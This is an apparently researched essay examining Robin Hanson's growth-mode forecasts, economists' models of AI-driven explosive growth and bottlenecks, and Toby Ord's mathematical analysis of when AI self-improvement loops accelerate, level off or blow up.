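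Hanson makes the test easier to pass by applying it to growth in "capacity", which disasters may keep people from using. This allowance is reasonable because humans lived through ice ages. *Large scale and regional demographic responses to climatic changes in Europe* (2025) reports that the number of dated sites in its study area fell by more than half late in the last ice age. But nobody can observe unused capacity, so a fall in population would not count against his claim.

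### How gradual the Industrial Revolution was

Garfinkel estimates that growth in total world output sped up from about 1600 to 1950, which is a gradual change. Much of the early acceleration may have had little to do with industry. Coal hardly mattered before the nineteenth century, while potatoes and maize from the Americas let farmers feed more people from poor land. China's population surged in the eighteenth century, which appears as acceleration on a population curve, yet estimates he cites from *The Economic History of China* show that its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter.

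Early modern Europe's growth wasn't unprecedented either. Its population rose by about 50% between 1500 and 1700, while China's doubled between 1000 and 1200, according to the atlas. Earlier surges of this kind had faded, which makes the later one look more like a new development, although the evidence for this comes from the same atlas.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds a break around 1700 in world population. His equation for the growth rate before then is

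$$\frac{\dot{N}}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_B}\right)$$

where N is population, T is 2,800 years and N_B is 390 million people. (The paper's abstract gives T as 2,080 years, apparently by mistake.) While population is small, growth is nearly exponential. As it approaches N_B, the growth rate begins to rise noticeably. From 1700 to 2000 the same equation fits with a T of 593 years and an N_B of 443 million. The two curves cross in 1693, at 580 million people, where the growth rate jumps from about 0.09% a year to 0.39%.

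This mixes the two accounts, because the growth rate rises with population on both sides of the break, as on a smooth curve, but the relation between them changes at the break, as in a step. The smooth part is weak before 1700, when the growth rate rose only by a factor of two and a half while population rose more than a hundredfold. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues likewise find that a hyperbola describes about 290 years of the industrial era, followed by a slowdown over the last six decades.

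The date of the break is less certain than it looks, because Yakovenko fitted a separate curve to each period, and two such curves will usually cross somewhere even if the change took centuries. His figures before 1800 also come from HYDE. The good fit of a hyperbola after 1700 doesn't refute Hanson, because the growth rate also keeps rising in the lower half of Hanson's S-curve.

Figures for total world output can make a sudden change look slow. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, explains in the discussion under Garfinkel's review that a technology affects total output only in proportion to the size of its sector. A huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed the total, because most of the economy was farming. So the gradual rise in world output is compatible with abrupt changes in British workshops.

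The location of the Industrial Revolution favours a step over a smooth curve. China was about as advanced as Britain and had roughly 30 times as many people, but Britain and its neighbours produced nearly all the key inventions. If population were the main cause, China would have been more likely to industrialise first. Christiano attributes this to noise, since random shocks in a model like Roodman's can shift an industrial revolution by about 500 years. His reply is consistent, but a model with that much noise would fit an industrial revolution in almost any country or century.

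### What the data rule out

The human population can't have grown at a constant rate throughout history. If it had always grown at today's 1% a year, the current 8 billion people would have been a single couple about 2,200 years ago. Zahid and colleagues make the same calculation with their much slower prehistoric rate of 0.04% a year. At that rate, a population of one billion in 1800 would have been only a few individuals 50,000 years ago. Growth must therefore have been even slower for most of human existence, however unreliable the ancient figures are.

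Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, takes up the question in *A note on historical economic growth*. He considers it undisputed that the period since the Industrial Revolution is far shorter than the eras before it and has had far faster growth. His best guess is that the past fits continuous acceleration reasonably but ambiguously. He is far from confident, and thinks perfect data might reveal some periods of acceleration and some distinct growth modes.

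The strict version of Kremer's model, in which the growth rate is proportional to population throughout the farming era, fits even the usual population estimates badly. A weaker acceleration and a constant growth rate both remain possible, because changing one estimate for AD 1 is enough to turn one into the other. The regional evidence doesn't settle whether farming raised the growth rate permanently, set off surges that soon ended, or arrived after a warmer climate had already sped up growth.

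## From past transitions to a forecast of the next one

Hanson forecasts the next transition by treating the few past ones as samples. He assumes that two quantities vary randomly, with fixed odds, from one growth mode to the next: how many times as fast the new mode grows as the old one, and how many times the economy doubles before another mode takes over. Each past value is then one guess at the next. The method needs no theory of why transitions happen, and it estimates the next mode's growth rate separately from the date of the transition.

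### The sample dates

Hanson forecasts the next era's doubling time by dividing industry's fitted doubling time of 6.3 years by each past speed-up. In his preferred CES model, hunters multiplied about 152 times as fast as animal brains had grown, farming grew 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry grew 144 times as fast as farming. These speed-ups give doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

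The sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, but it gives a doubling time for the next mode of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. It includes the unexplained mode between farming and industry, which doubled every 58 years, so two of its speed-ups are only about 15-fold and fourfold. The narrow range of one to two weeks appears only when a model merges those two speed-ups into one.

To estimate the date of the next transition, Hanson asks when the industrial mode would end if it lasted for as many doublings as an earlier mode. The CES model allows two ways of counting doublings. One includes everything a mode has added to world product, and the other includes only the doublings of the mode's own part of the economy after it becomes the larger part.

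| Model and count | If industry lasts like the 58-year mode | Like farming | Like hunting | Like brains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of exponentials | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth in world product | – | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, the mode's own doublings | – | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates (1963, 1976 and 1996) had already passed when Hanson published them. That doesn't refute the method, because if lengths are random, the third of three modes has a one in three chance of outlasting the other two. But the choice of count alone moves the date based on farming by 91 years. The 2066 date may be an error, since the other dates in its row imply about 15.5 years per doubling, which would put it near 2048.

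The 2008 IEEE Spectrum article simplifies the calculation and makes it less consistent. Hanson writes that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Only the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years gives a result close to his range, but his factor of 60 comes from the observed 15 years.

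He also says that the economy has doubled ten times under industry, more than under hunting or farming, so another transition seems overdue. If industry instead lasts 16 doublings, as brain growth did, he expects the transition around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098. The 2075 date requires growth to keep speeding up as it does in the CES model, which it hasn't done so far.

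### How fast the switch would be

Hanson's paper includes an example in which the economy ends up doubling every 2.3 weeks and the transition is as gradual, in the CES sense, as the industrial one. The new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

The table shows how the growth rate would change over those years under the S-curve formula. It starts from a 15-year doubling time and uses industry's fitted power of 0.094.

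| Years from the midpoint | Doubling time |
|---:|---:|
| −5 | 12 years |
| −4 | 8 years |
| −3 | 3 years |
| −2 | 10 months |
| −1 | 12 weeks |
| 0 | 4.6 weeks |
| +1 | 2.8 weeks |
| +2 | 2.4 weeks |

The growth rate climbs from 10% to 90% of the way to its final level in about three years. With farming's power of 2.4, the same climb takes about six weeks. Eight weeks before the midpoint, the economy would be growing at about 10% a year, which people could mistake for a boom, and eight weeks after the midpoint it would be growing at almost its final rate. Governments publish output figures quarterly, so they might have one data point from the entire change.

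Hanson has given several estimates of how long the transition will take, all nearer to the industrial case. In *Testing My Growth Model* he expects it to take less than five years. In *AI risk again*, an Overcoming Bias post from soon after the release of ChatGPT, he says roughly a decade. Simple scaling gives about seven years, since the industrial climb took about 47% of a farming-era doubling and the next would take the same share of a 15-year doubling.

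### Why it would take a substitute for human labour

The sample method doesn't identify what would cause the next transition, so Hanson looks for a cause by eliminating candidates. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology, he argues in the IEEE Spectrum article, would only make capital for manufacturing much cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. Labour, however, earns most income, so only something that replaced or greatly improved it would affect enough of the economy at once.

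Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without setting off such a jump. Hanson explains this by picturing tasks as points on a landscape, with higher ground where humans have a bigger advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on the hills. The sea covers the tasks that machines do better, and it rises as machines get cheaper or smarter.

Improving machines affect wages in two ways. They take over some tasks, which hurts the people who did them. But tasks also complement each other, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. Saddle makers and stable hands lost income to cars, while machinists and car designers earned more. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses, because machines have taken over only a few tasks at a time.

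If the shore reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise in the water would flood a huge number of tasks at once. Hanson expects a plateau if the cheapest smart machines are whole-brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to locate every part of every neuron, then simulate how each part responds to its inputs. The emulation should behave like the person scanned, so its strengths and weaknesses would match a human's on most tasks. Once emulations became cheaper than people at one job, they would be close to being cheaper at nearly every other job.

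He guesses that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. In 2008 he thought that hardware and scanning would be good enough in a few decades, but that models of every type of neuron part might take longer. The plateau is less likely with AI built in some other way. A system that is very good at mathematics and poor at plumbing would take over some kinds of work before others, so the economy would speed up more gradually.

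Once the plateau floods, Hanson gives three reasons for faster growth:

1. Factories can build a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise a human one. He thinks this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate.
2. Computing has been getting cheaper much faster than the economy grows. When computers are the workforce, the cost of labour falls at that faster rate.
3. A faster-growing economy uses more computers and spends more on improving them, so they improve faster still.

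These reasons don't easily explain a 60-fold speed-up, let alone a 250-fold one. If the cost of workers halves every two years and the economy doubles just as often, it grows about seven times as fast as now. The third reason would have to account for most of the remaining speed-up, and he doesn't say how large its effect is.

His own growth model gives a similarly modest estimate. Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, uses a standard model that takes the rate of technological progress as given. At first, computers are expensive and do only the tasks where their advantage is largest. As they get cheaper, they take over tasks where their advantage is small, and eventually replace people and push wages down. The number of machine workers then grows so fast that the income of each one falls. According to a passage quoted by a reader under *Testing My Growth Model*,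 growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

That is a tenfold speed-up, well below the smallest jump on Hanson's list. The economic model's doubling time of 18 months is also about 34 times as long as the extrapolation's 2.3 weeks. He described his parameters as conservative, but the two methods support each other only loosely, since both predict a large rise in growth but differ widely on its size.

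Hanson now relies more on an argument about factories to explain a doubling time of months. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he says that most factories need only a few months to turn out goods worth their own construction cost. If factories could make everything they need, the economy could double every few months today. They can't make human workers, whose numbers take decades to double, but human-level AI would remove that limit.

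The comparison makes factories look more productive than they are, because part of the value of what they sell comes from materials and parts they buy. It also leaves out houses, roads and power lines. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and produces somewhat under $30 trillion a year, so copying all its capital would take more than two years of its entire output. Unlimited machine workers would get more out of each building and machine, which would shorten that time, but Hanson doesn't calculate by how much.

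### The economists' case for explosive growth

Economists who study explosive growth usually define it as growth in world product of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles every 2.6 years, about six times as fast as in Hanson's industrial era. Hanson's forecast is for much faster growth than this, since an economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow about seven millionfold in a year.

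Tom Davidson argues in a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving that AI could restart an old feedback loop, in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported a larger population, and more people produced more ideas. The loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. If AI systems can do the work of people in both production and research, extra output can pay for more AI systems, which can then produce more ideas and output.

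Davidson also considers the view that growth rose in steps. This view gives less reason than a smooth curve to expect explosive growth this century, but it doesn't rule such growth out. Someone who accepts that growth has jumped before but denies that it can jump again has to explain the difference. This argument is a weaker and safer form of Hanson's, since it uses past jumps only to show that another is possible, not to predict its size or date.

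In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert on long-run growth was at least 90% confident that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey included growth rates from 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention AI or earlier growth, so the forecasts may mostly extend the twentieth-century trend.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make the mathematical condition explicit. In their simplest model, output is

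$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

where A is technology and K is everything that people can accumulate by investing. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. Ideas get harder to find, so doubling the research effort raises technology by less than double in the long run. Call that factor 2^ρ, so that doubling both K and research effort multiplies output by 2^(β+ρ). If β + ρ is above 1, output more than doubles, there is more than twice as much to reinvest, and growth accelerates.

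The best estimate they know of for ρ in the American economy is 0.32, so growth accelerates on its own only if β is above 0.68. While people do the work, K consists of buildings and machines, and β is about 0.3. That makes ρ + β 0.62, which is too low. If AI can do all human work, investment can buy workers as well. Twice as many factories with twice as many workers make twice as much, so β is about 1. The sum is then 1.32, and growth accelerates even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

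They also show that growth could pass 30% with no new technology at all, provided that AI workers are cheap enough. In this second model, the condition is

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

Here c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that goes into investment. Erdil and Besiroglu take a published guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and calculate that hardware this fast would cost about $15,000. At that cost, an investment share of 20% is enough, and many countries already reach it. But if the brain's work takes ten times as much computation, c is $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. The guess could easily be off by that much, though falling hardware prices would eventually make up for a tenfold error.

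Their remaining argument is that automating many tasks in a short period could raise output so much that growth would be explosive for a while, even if it later slowed. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They also report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance, assuming someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

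In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond rejects both forecasts, though he expects AI to speed up science and the economy a great deal. He mainly objects that the result follows almost automatically from the models, in which growth fades if returns are slightly below 1 and output grows towards infinity if they are slightly above it. He doubts that the 0.32 return on research would hold if AI researchers became plentiful, and expects it to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. He compares AI researchers to migrant workers in Qatar, where the supply is so large that each extra worker adds very little.

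Davidson, like Roodman, finds that steady exponential growth is just as fragile in these models, so a critic can't use fragility to favour growth of 2% a year over 30%. The comparison with Qatar is weaker than it looks because Qatar's migrants work with a limited stock of capital, while in Erdil and Besiroglu's model investment expands capital and the workforce together. Hammond needs evidence that research returns will collapse, and the well-documented fall in research productivity isn't enough because the estimate of 0.32 already includes it.

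His better argument is that increasing returns in every firm need not produce increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria that gets more efficient as it grows can reinvest its profits in making more pizza, but eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with hamburgers.

The most serious objection concerns tasks that machines can't do or that customers want people to do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones develop it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and Hammond builds on their work. When tasks complement each other, the economy's growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Suppose that AI makes two thirds of all work free, but every product still needs the remaining third in fixed proportion. If everyone moves into that third, output can triple, but AI can't raise it further. Spread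 over ten years, this is growth of almost 12% a year, after which growth returns to its old rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such bottlenecks are possible, but they object that critics rarely calculate how tight the bottlenecks are, and that many critics imagine an AI that can't fully replace people. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI can do everything people do or, in Hanson's picture, how many peaks stay above the water. If AI can do everything, including physical work and jobs in which customers prefer a human, labour bottlenecks disappear by definition.

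Hammond's own forecast is also a kind of step model. He follows the economist Thomas Philippon, who argues that technology grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. That amount has risen only a few times, in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930. Hammond expects AI to raise it again, with a temporary burst of growth during the transition. On this view, the economy has rare breaks, but percentage growth slows between them, which conflicts with Hanson's eras of steady exponential growth.

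More recent forecasts by economists are far lower, and mostly concern the near future. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that it will add 2.8. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and accepts that its abilities will keep growing very fast, but expects only a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two. That expectation is compatible with Hanson's forecast for 2075.

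It may also be hard to tell whether growth is explosive. The economist Phil Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP "is not a quantity", because it depends on how statisticians deal with new goods. Hanson's data already have this problem, because they rely on DeLong's rough correction for new goods. The problem would be worse in an economy that changed completely every few months, since almost all of its goods would be new.

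### How much a few cases can support

Even if every speed-up comes from one unchanging distribution, three examples are weak evidence about the fourth. When four numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution, the last is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth, so it falls between the smallest and largest of the first three only half the time. On Hanson's assumption, then, the chance that the next doubling time lies between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks is one in two. If the comparison between brains and people doesn't count, there are only two examples and the chance is one in three. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* makes the same objection to Hanson's estimate of the transition's length, and says that error bars from three data points "ought to be massive".

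Hanson's list also includes only large speed-ups, because he counts an era as new only if growth became far faster. A tripling of the growth rate would count as part of an existing era or as half of a slow transition, as happened to the 58-year mode when he moved to the CES model. The list therefore shows that large changes have occurred, but it can't show that the next change will be large.

The method can be tested on the past by asking what a forecaster in 1700 would have predicted knowing only about brains, hunting and farming. From the two earlier speed-ups, the forecaster would have predicted that the next doubling time would be between 3.7 and 6 years. Hanson's fitted 6.3 years is close to that, but the shortest doubling time the world economy has sustained is about 15 years. The date forecast is worse. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, it would have ended around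 AD 3200, and if it had lasted for as many as brains, around AD 9700. The earlier date is off by only 1.3 farming-era doublings, though, and 1.3 doublings today would take about 20 years.

Physical limits are a problem for the forecast, apart from any question about what machines can do. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 trillion watts, which is about 13 doublings more. If energy use kept pace with output, an economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would need all of that sunlight after 30 weeks. This isn't a strict limit on growth, because output can grow faster than energy use, especially if much of it is computation. Hanson says that an AI economy would have plenty of room to grow before it ran short of energy or materials, but at that pace the room wouldn't last many years.

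Hanson doesn't expect very fast growth to last. Even a mode that doubled every two years and lasted for twenty doublings would end after forty years, and he thinks growth would probably reach fundamental limits within a few decades. But his two regularities also conflict. In an industry-like transition to a 2.3-week mode, world product doubles about 34 times during the three-year transition. No earlier mode lasted for more than 16 doublings, so by the rule he uses to date the next transition, the new mode should end before the transition to it is complete. Hanson partly accepts this, and suggests in *AI risk again* that an even faster mode might follow within a year or two.

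### What Hanson says now

Hanson's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive depends little on the sample dates. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he thought it was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he put his median at about 2150 and was fairly sure it would not come within thirty years. He noted that impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that one had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research in the 1980s. In *AI risk again*, written after ChatGPT came out, he expected the next economic transition "in the next few centuries".

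His main evidence is how much the economy pays for AI. It spends far more on human workers than on machines, more on machines than on computers, and more on computers than on AI. He said that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu reject this kind of reasoning in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They say that extrapolating from the share of the economy AI has automated would put full automation centuries away. They prefer to count the core abilities AI still lacks and ask how quickly it has gained others.

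A low share of the economy also means less in Hanson's own theory than he suggests. A new growth mode starts out tiny by definition, as industry did in his sum of exponentials, and its growth rate reveals it. A sector with 0.1% of the economy that doubled its share every year would reach about half in nine years.

Hanson has not publicly moved the date much in response to newer systems. In *AI is Acceleration*, a February 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about AI's effects on society. He argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, and that AI may only make the changes come sooner. He still expects wages to fall below what humans can live on once AI can replace almost all labour. When a reader objected that today's systems can't do many human tasks and that brain emulation is far off, someone,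 evidently Hanson, replied that the post made no claim about when either would arrive.

The larger change in his outlook concerns population. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. He expects population to peak in about thirty years and then fall, shrinking the economy and slowing innovation. Innovation might not recover for centuries, until well after fertility rises again.

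He estimates how much innovation is left with a short calculation. An economy that keeps halving every H years produces only a finite total, however long it lasts. An economy of the same starting size that doubles every D years would produce that total in

$$T = D \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{H}{D}\right)$$

years. He takes a doubling time of 23.9 years, the average since 1980. If women have 1.48 children on average, population halves every 60 years, and T is 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, as much as the world would otherwise have seen by about 2097. With 1.68 children the total is 92 years' worth, and with 1.05 it is 58. If population peaks in 2084, as the United Nations expects, the middle figure rises to about a century.

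The post's doubling time of 24 years is also longer than the 15 years used in Hanson's growth-mode forecast, partly because the post leaves out DeLong's correction for new goods.

Cheap human-level AI could prevent the decline by replacing the missing people, but Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to build it in time. If it arrived in 2150, his earlier median estimate, it would be too late in all three of his cases. The industrial era would then end in a long contraction, and the next growth mode, if there is one, could not begin until population had recovered.

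## When a self-improvement loop accelerates and when it blows up

A loop in which AI systems build better AI systems wouldn't depend on birth rates, because people could copy the machines that do the research. The loop speeds up or slows down depending on how much each improvement helps with the next. The usual model is again the equation $\dot{A} = kA^r$, where A is now the ability of AI systems.

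If r is 0, present ability has no effect on the rate of improvement, so A rises by the same amount every year. In general, each doubling of A takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | A becomes infinite |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years | never |
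| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 14 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years | after 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 2 years | after 2 years |

Crossing r = 1 changes the mathematics completely but makes little difference at first. Values of 0.9 and 1.1 both produce a thousandfold gain in roughly a decade, and someone with noisy measurements could easily confuse the two cases.

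Recent models get r from Charles Jones's equation for the growth of ideas. Ord shows how this works when A measures computational efficiency, the amount of thinking that AI does with a given amount of computing power. If that computing power, C, stays fixed, the number of digital researchers is proportional to CA. Putting them into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta\,(CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

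Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. So r equals 1 + λ − β, and the loop accelerates when λ is larger than β. Suppose doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, who together do 1.5 times as much research. Progress then speeds up if the next 1% improvement takes 1.3 times as much research as before, and slows down if it takes 1.6 times as much.

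Ord points out that this describes an explosion in labour, since it multiplies researchers without making any of them smarter. He considers it a lower bound because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence, which nobody has yet properly modelled.

### Solomonoff's machine scientists

In the simplest example of a loop that blows up, human researchers have been doubling computing speed every two years, and then AI systems of equal ability take over. Two years later the chips are twice as fast. The AI researchers run on those chips, so they also work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time speed is infinite.

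Ord credits this model to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic complexity theory, though the four-year figure belongs to later retellings. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, and that twice as many computer scientists would double it every two. He also assumed that people spend a constant sum each year on machine scientists. His equations are

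$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = ac$$

where c is the size of the research community, humans and machines together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The constant a is 0.173, which gives the four-year doubling. R is yearly spending, in units of what it would cost at the start to build machines equal to the whole human community.

The community reaches infinity for any spending R above zero. This takes about 4.6 years when R is 1, about 11 years when R is 0.1, and about 21.5 years when R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes it take less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

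In Solomonoff's main case, people spend $10 million a year once $100 million would buy machines equal to ten thousand scientists, so R is 0.1. By his equations, the community takes about five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the equations go to infinity, and a hundred times six weeks before. He claimed only the hundredfold increase and, like Ord, didn't take the infinity literally. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since that had required one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits.

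### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the power-law equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at some date. To find out when this happens in general, Ord replaces $kA^r$ with an unspecified function f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If A grows at rate f(A), the time it takes to go from its current level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If f(A) stays positive and this integral is finite, A becomes infinite after that amount of time. With f(A) = A log A, A grows faster than exponentially, but the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at every date.

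For example, let A start at 10 and let its number of zeros double every year. A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10 quadrillion after four. Its growth rate also doubles every year, yet A is finite at every date. If growth instead follows a slightly stronger function, A(log A)², A becomes infinite in a finite time. If the number of zeros again doubles in the first year, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so A is infinite after two years.

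The function A log A could describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another. Ord found that Kurzweil had already suggested this in 2003, partly because Kurzweil couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of functions produces faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity in a finite time, and a little duplicated work or a slight shortage of good ideas would push the loop out of that range.

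Measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will become infinite. Suppose AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability never becomes infinite, but a forecaster who knows only the power-law equation would conclude that it must.

### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers have to design, train and start using a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, as biologists do for populations and physicists do for nuclear chain reactions. It could be decades for a new way of making chips, months for better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), or seconds for rewriting the scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools).

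Suppose that A starts at 1 and each generation adds A². After each generation, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. If A instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per generation, it would become infinite by the end of the first generation, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

If each generation takes a fixed time, A can never become infinite, however fast the gains grow, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some positive minimum.

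By Ord's theorem, a self-improvement loop reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

| Generation times, in months | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5, … points | Gains of 10 points each | A doubles each time |
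|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, … | levels off 20 points up | linear growth | exponential growth |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, … | levels off 20 points up | roughly exponential growth | faster than exponential, always finite |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | 20 points up at month 24 | infinite at month 24 | infinite at month 24 |

In the middle row, the generation times are 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, reaching about five years after a hundred generations and about 14 after a million. If the times are instead 12 months divided by 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, they add up to less than 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this difference when he improved Solomonoff's model. Machines don't have to double in speed every generation for the loop to blow up. It still does if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if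 it is only n times as fast.

The cutoff is very sharp, but it is a poor guide to what people would experience. Ord gives an example that meets both conditions, in which the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n points. A reaches infinity after about a hundred years, but a year before that it has risen by only about 460 points. In the middle row of the table, the loop that doubles A every time never reaches infinity, yet it passes 460 within three years. Ord says that ruling out infinity doesn't make a loop safe. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

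Generation time is also different from doubling time. If each generation takes six months and squares A, the doubling time halves every six months and approaches zero. But A remains finite because the generation time is still six months. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

The loops with the shortest generation times are probably the weakest. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review systems that improve themselves and find that most soon level off. When a language model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answers, for instance, the gains stop after a few rounds, and without outside feedback its revisions often make its reasoning worse. Zhang and colleagues compare this levelling off with von Neumann's proposed threshold for machines that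 build machines, below which each machine builds a simpler one and above which each can build a more complex one. They hypothesise that AI may need to simulate its own workings to cross a similar threshold.

Much of the evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024, in loops that changed the scaffold around the model but not the model itself. Ord would expect those loops to stall, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Their results are weak evidence about slower loops in which AI helps train a new model.

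### From one steady rate to another

Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum, since some part of every improvement takes time. If each generation still multiplies ability by about the same factor, he expects an explosion to go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and AI ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate climbs.
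3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much faster machine pace.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each generation improves AI by 50%. The first takes a year, and each one after it takes 30% less time than the one before. If generations can keep getting shorter without limit, ability becomes infinite after 40 months. If no generation can take less than half a month, ability at month 40 is about 130 times its starting level. By then it is doubling every 26 days, compared with every 20 months at the start. The growth rate has risen 24-fold and stays there. Another year at that rate multiplies ability by about 17,000.

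Ord doesn't mention Hanson, but the first three phases have nearly the same form as a transition between Hanson's growth modes. In both, growth is exponential before and after, and in between the growth rate climbs along something like an S-curve. During the climb, a hyperbola will fit well for a while. A forecaster who extended it would wrongly predict an infinity, much as von Foerster did for population.

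Ord's account resembles Hanson's only in shape. Hanson describes the whole economy, while Ord describes the ability of AI systems, which could grow much faster than output. Hanson estimates the new growth rate from past speed-ups. In Ord's account, the new rate depends on how much each generation adds and how short a generation can get, both of which people could in principle measure. Past economic transitions are therefore not evidence that an AI loop would follow these phases, or that it would speed up 60-fold or 250-fold.

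The ceiling could also be much lower than people often assume. The limit might be what silicon chips or neural networks can do, or a lack of data on skills that nobody has written down. So an explosion could end well short of the best possible intelligence, and two explosions might end at different levels.

The phases describe what would happen if a strong loop got going. But Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of his interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026.

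### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the shape of its growth depends partly on how people measure it. In chess, researchers usually rate players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by 78% a year, which is exponential growth. Ord says neither description is more correct.

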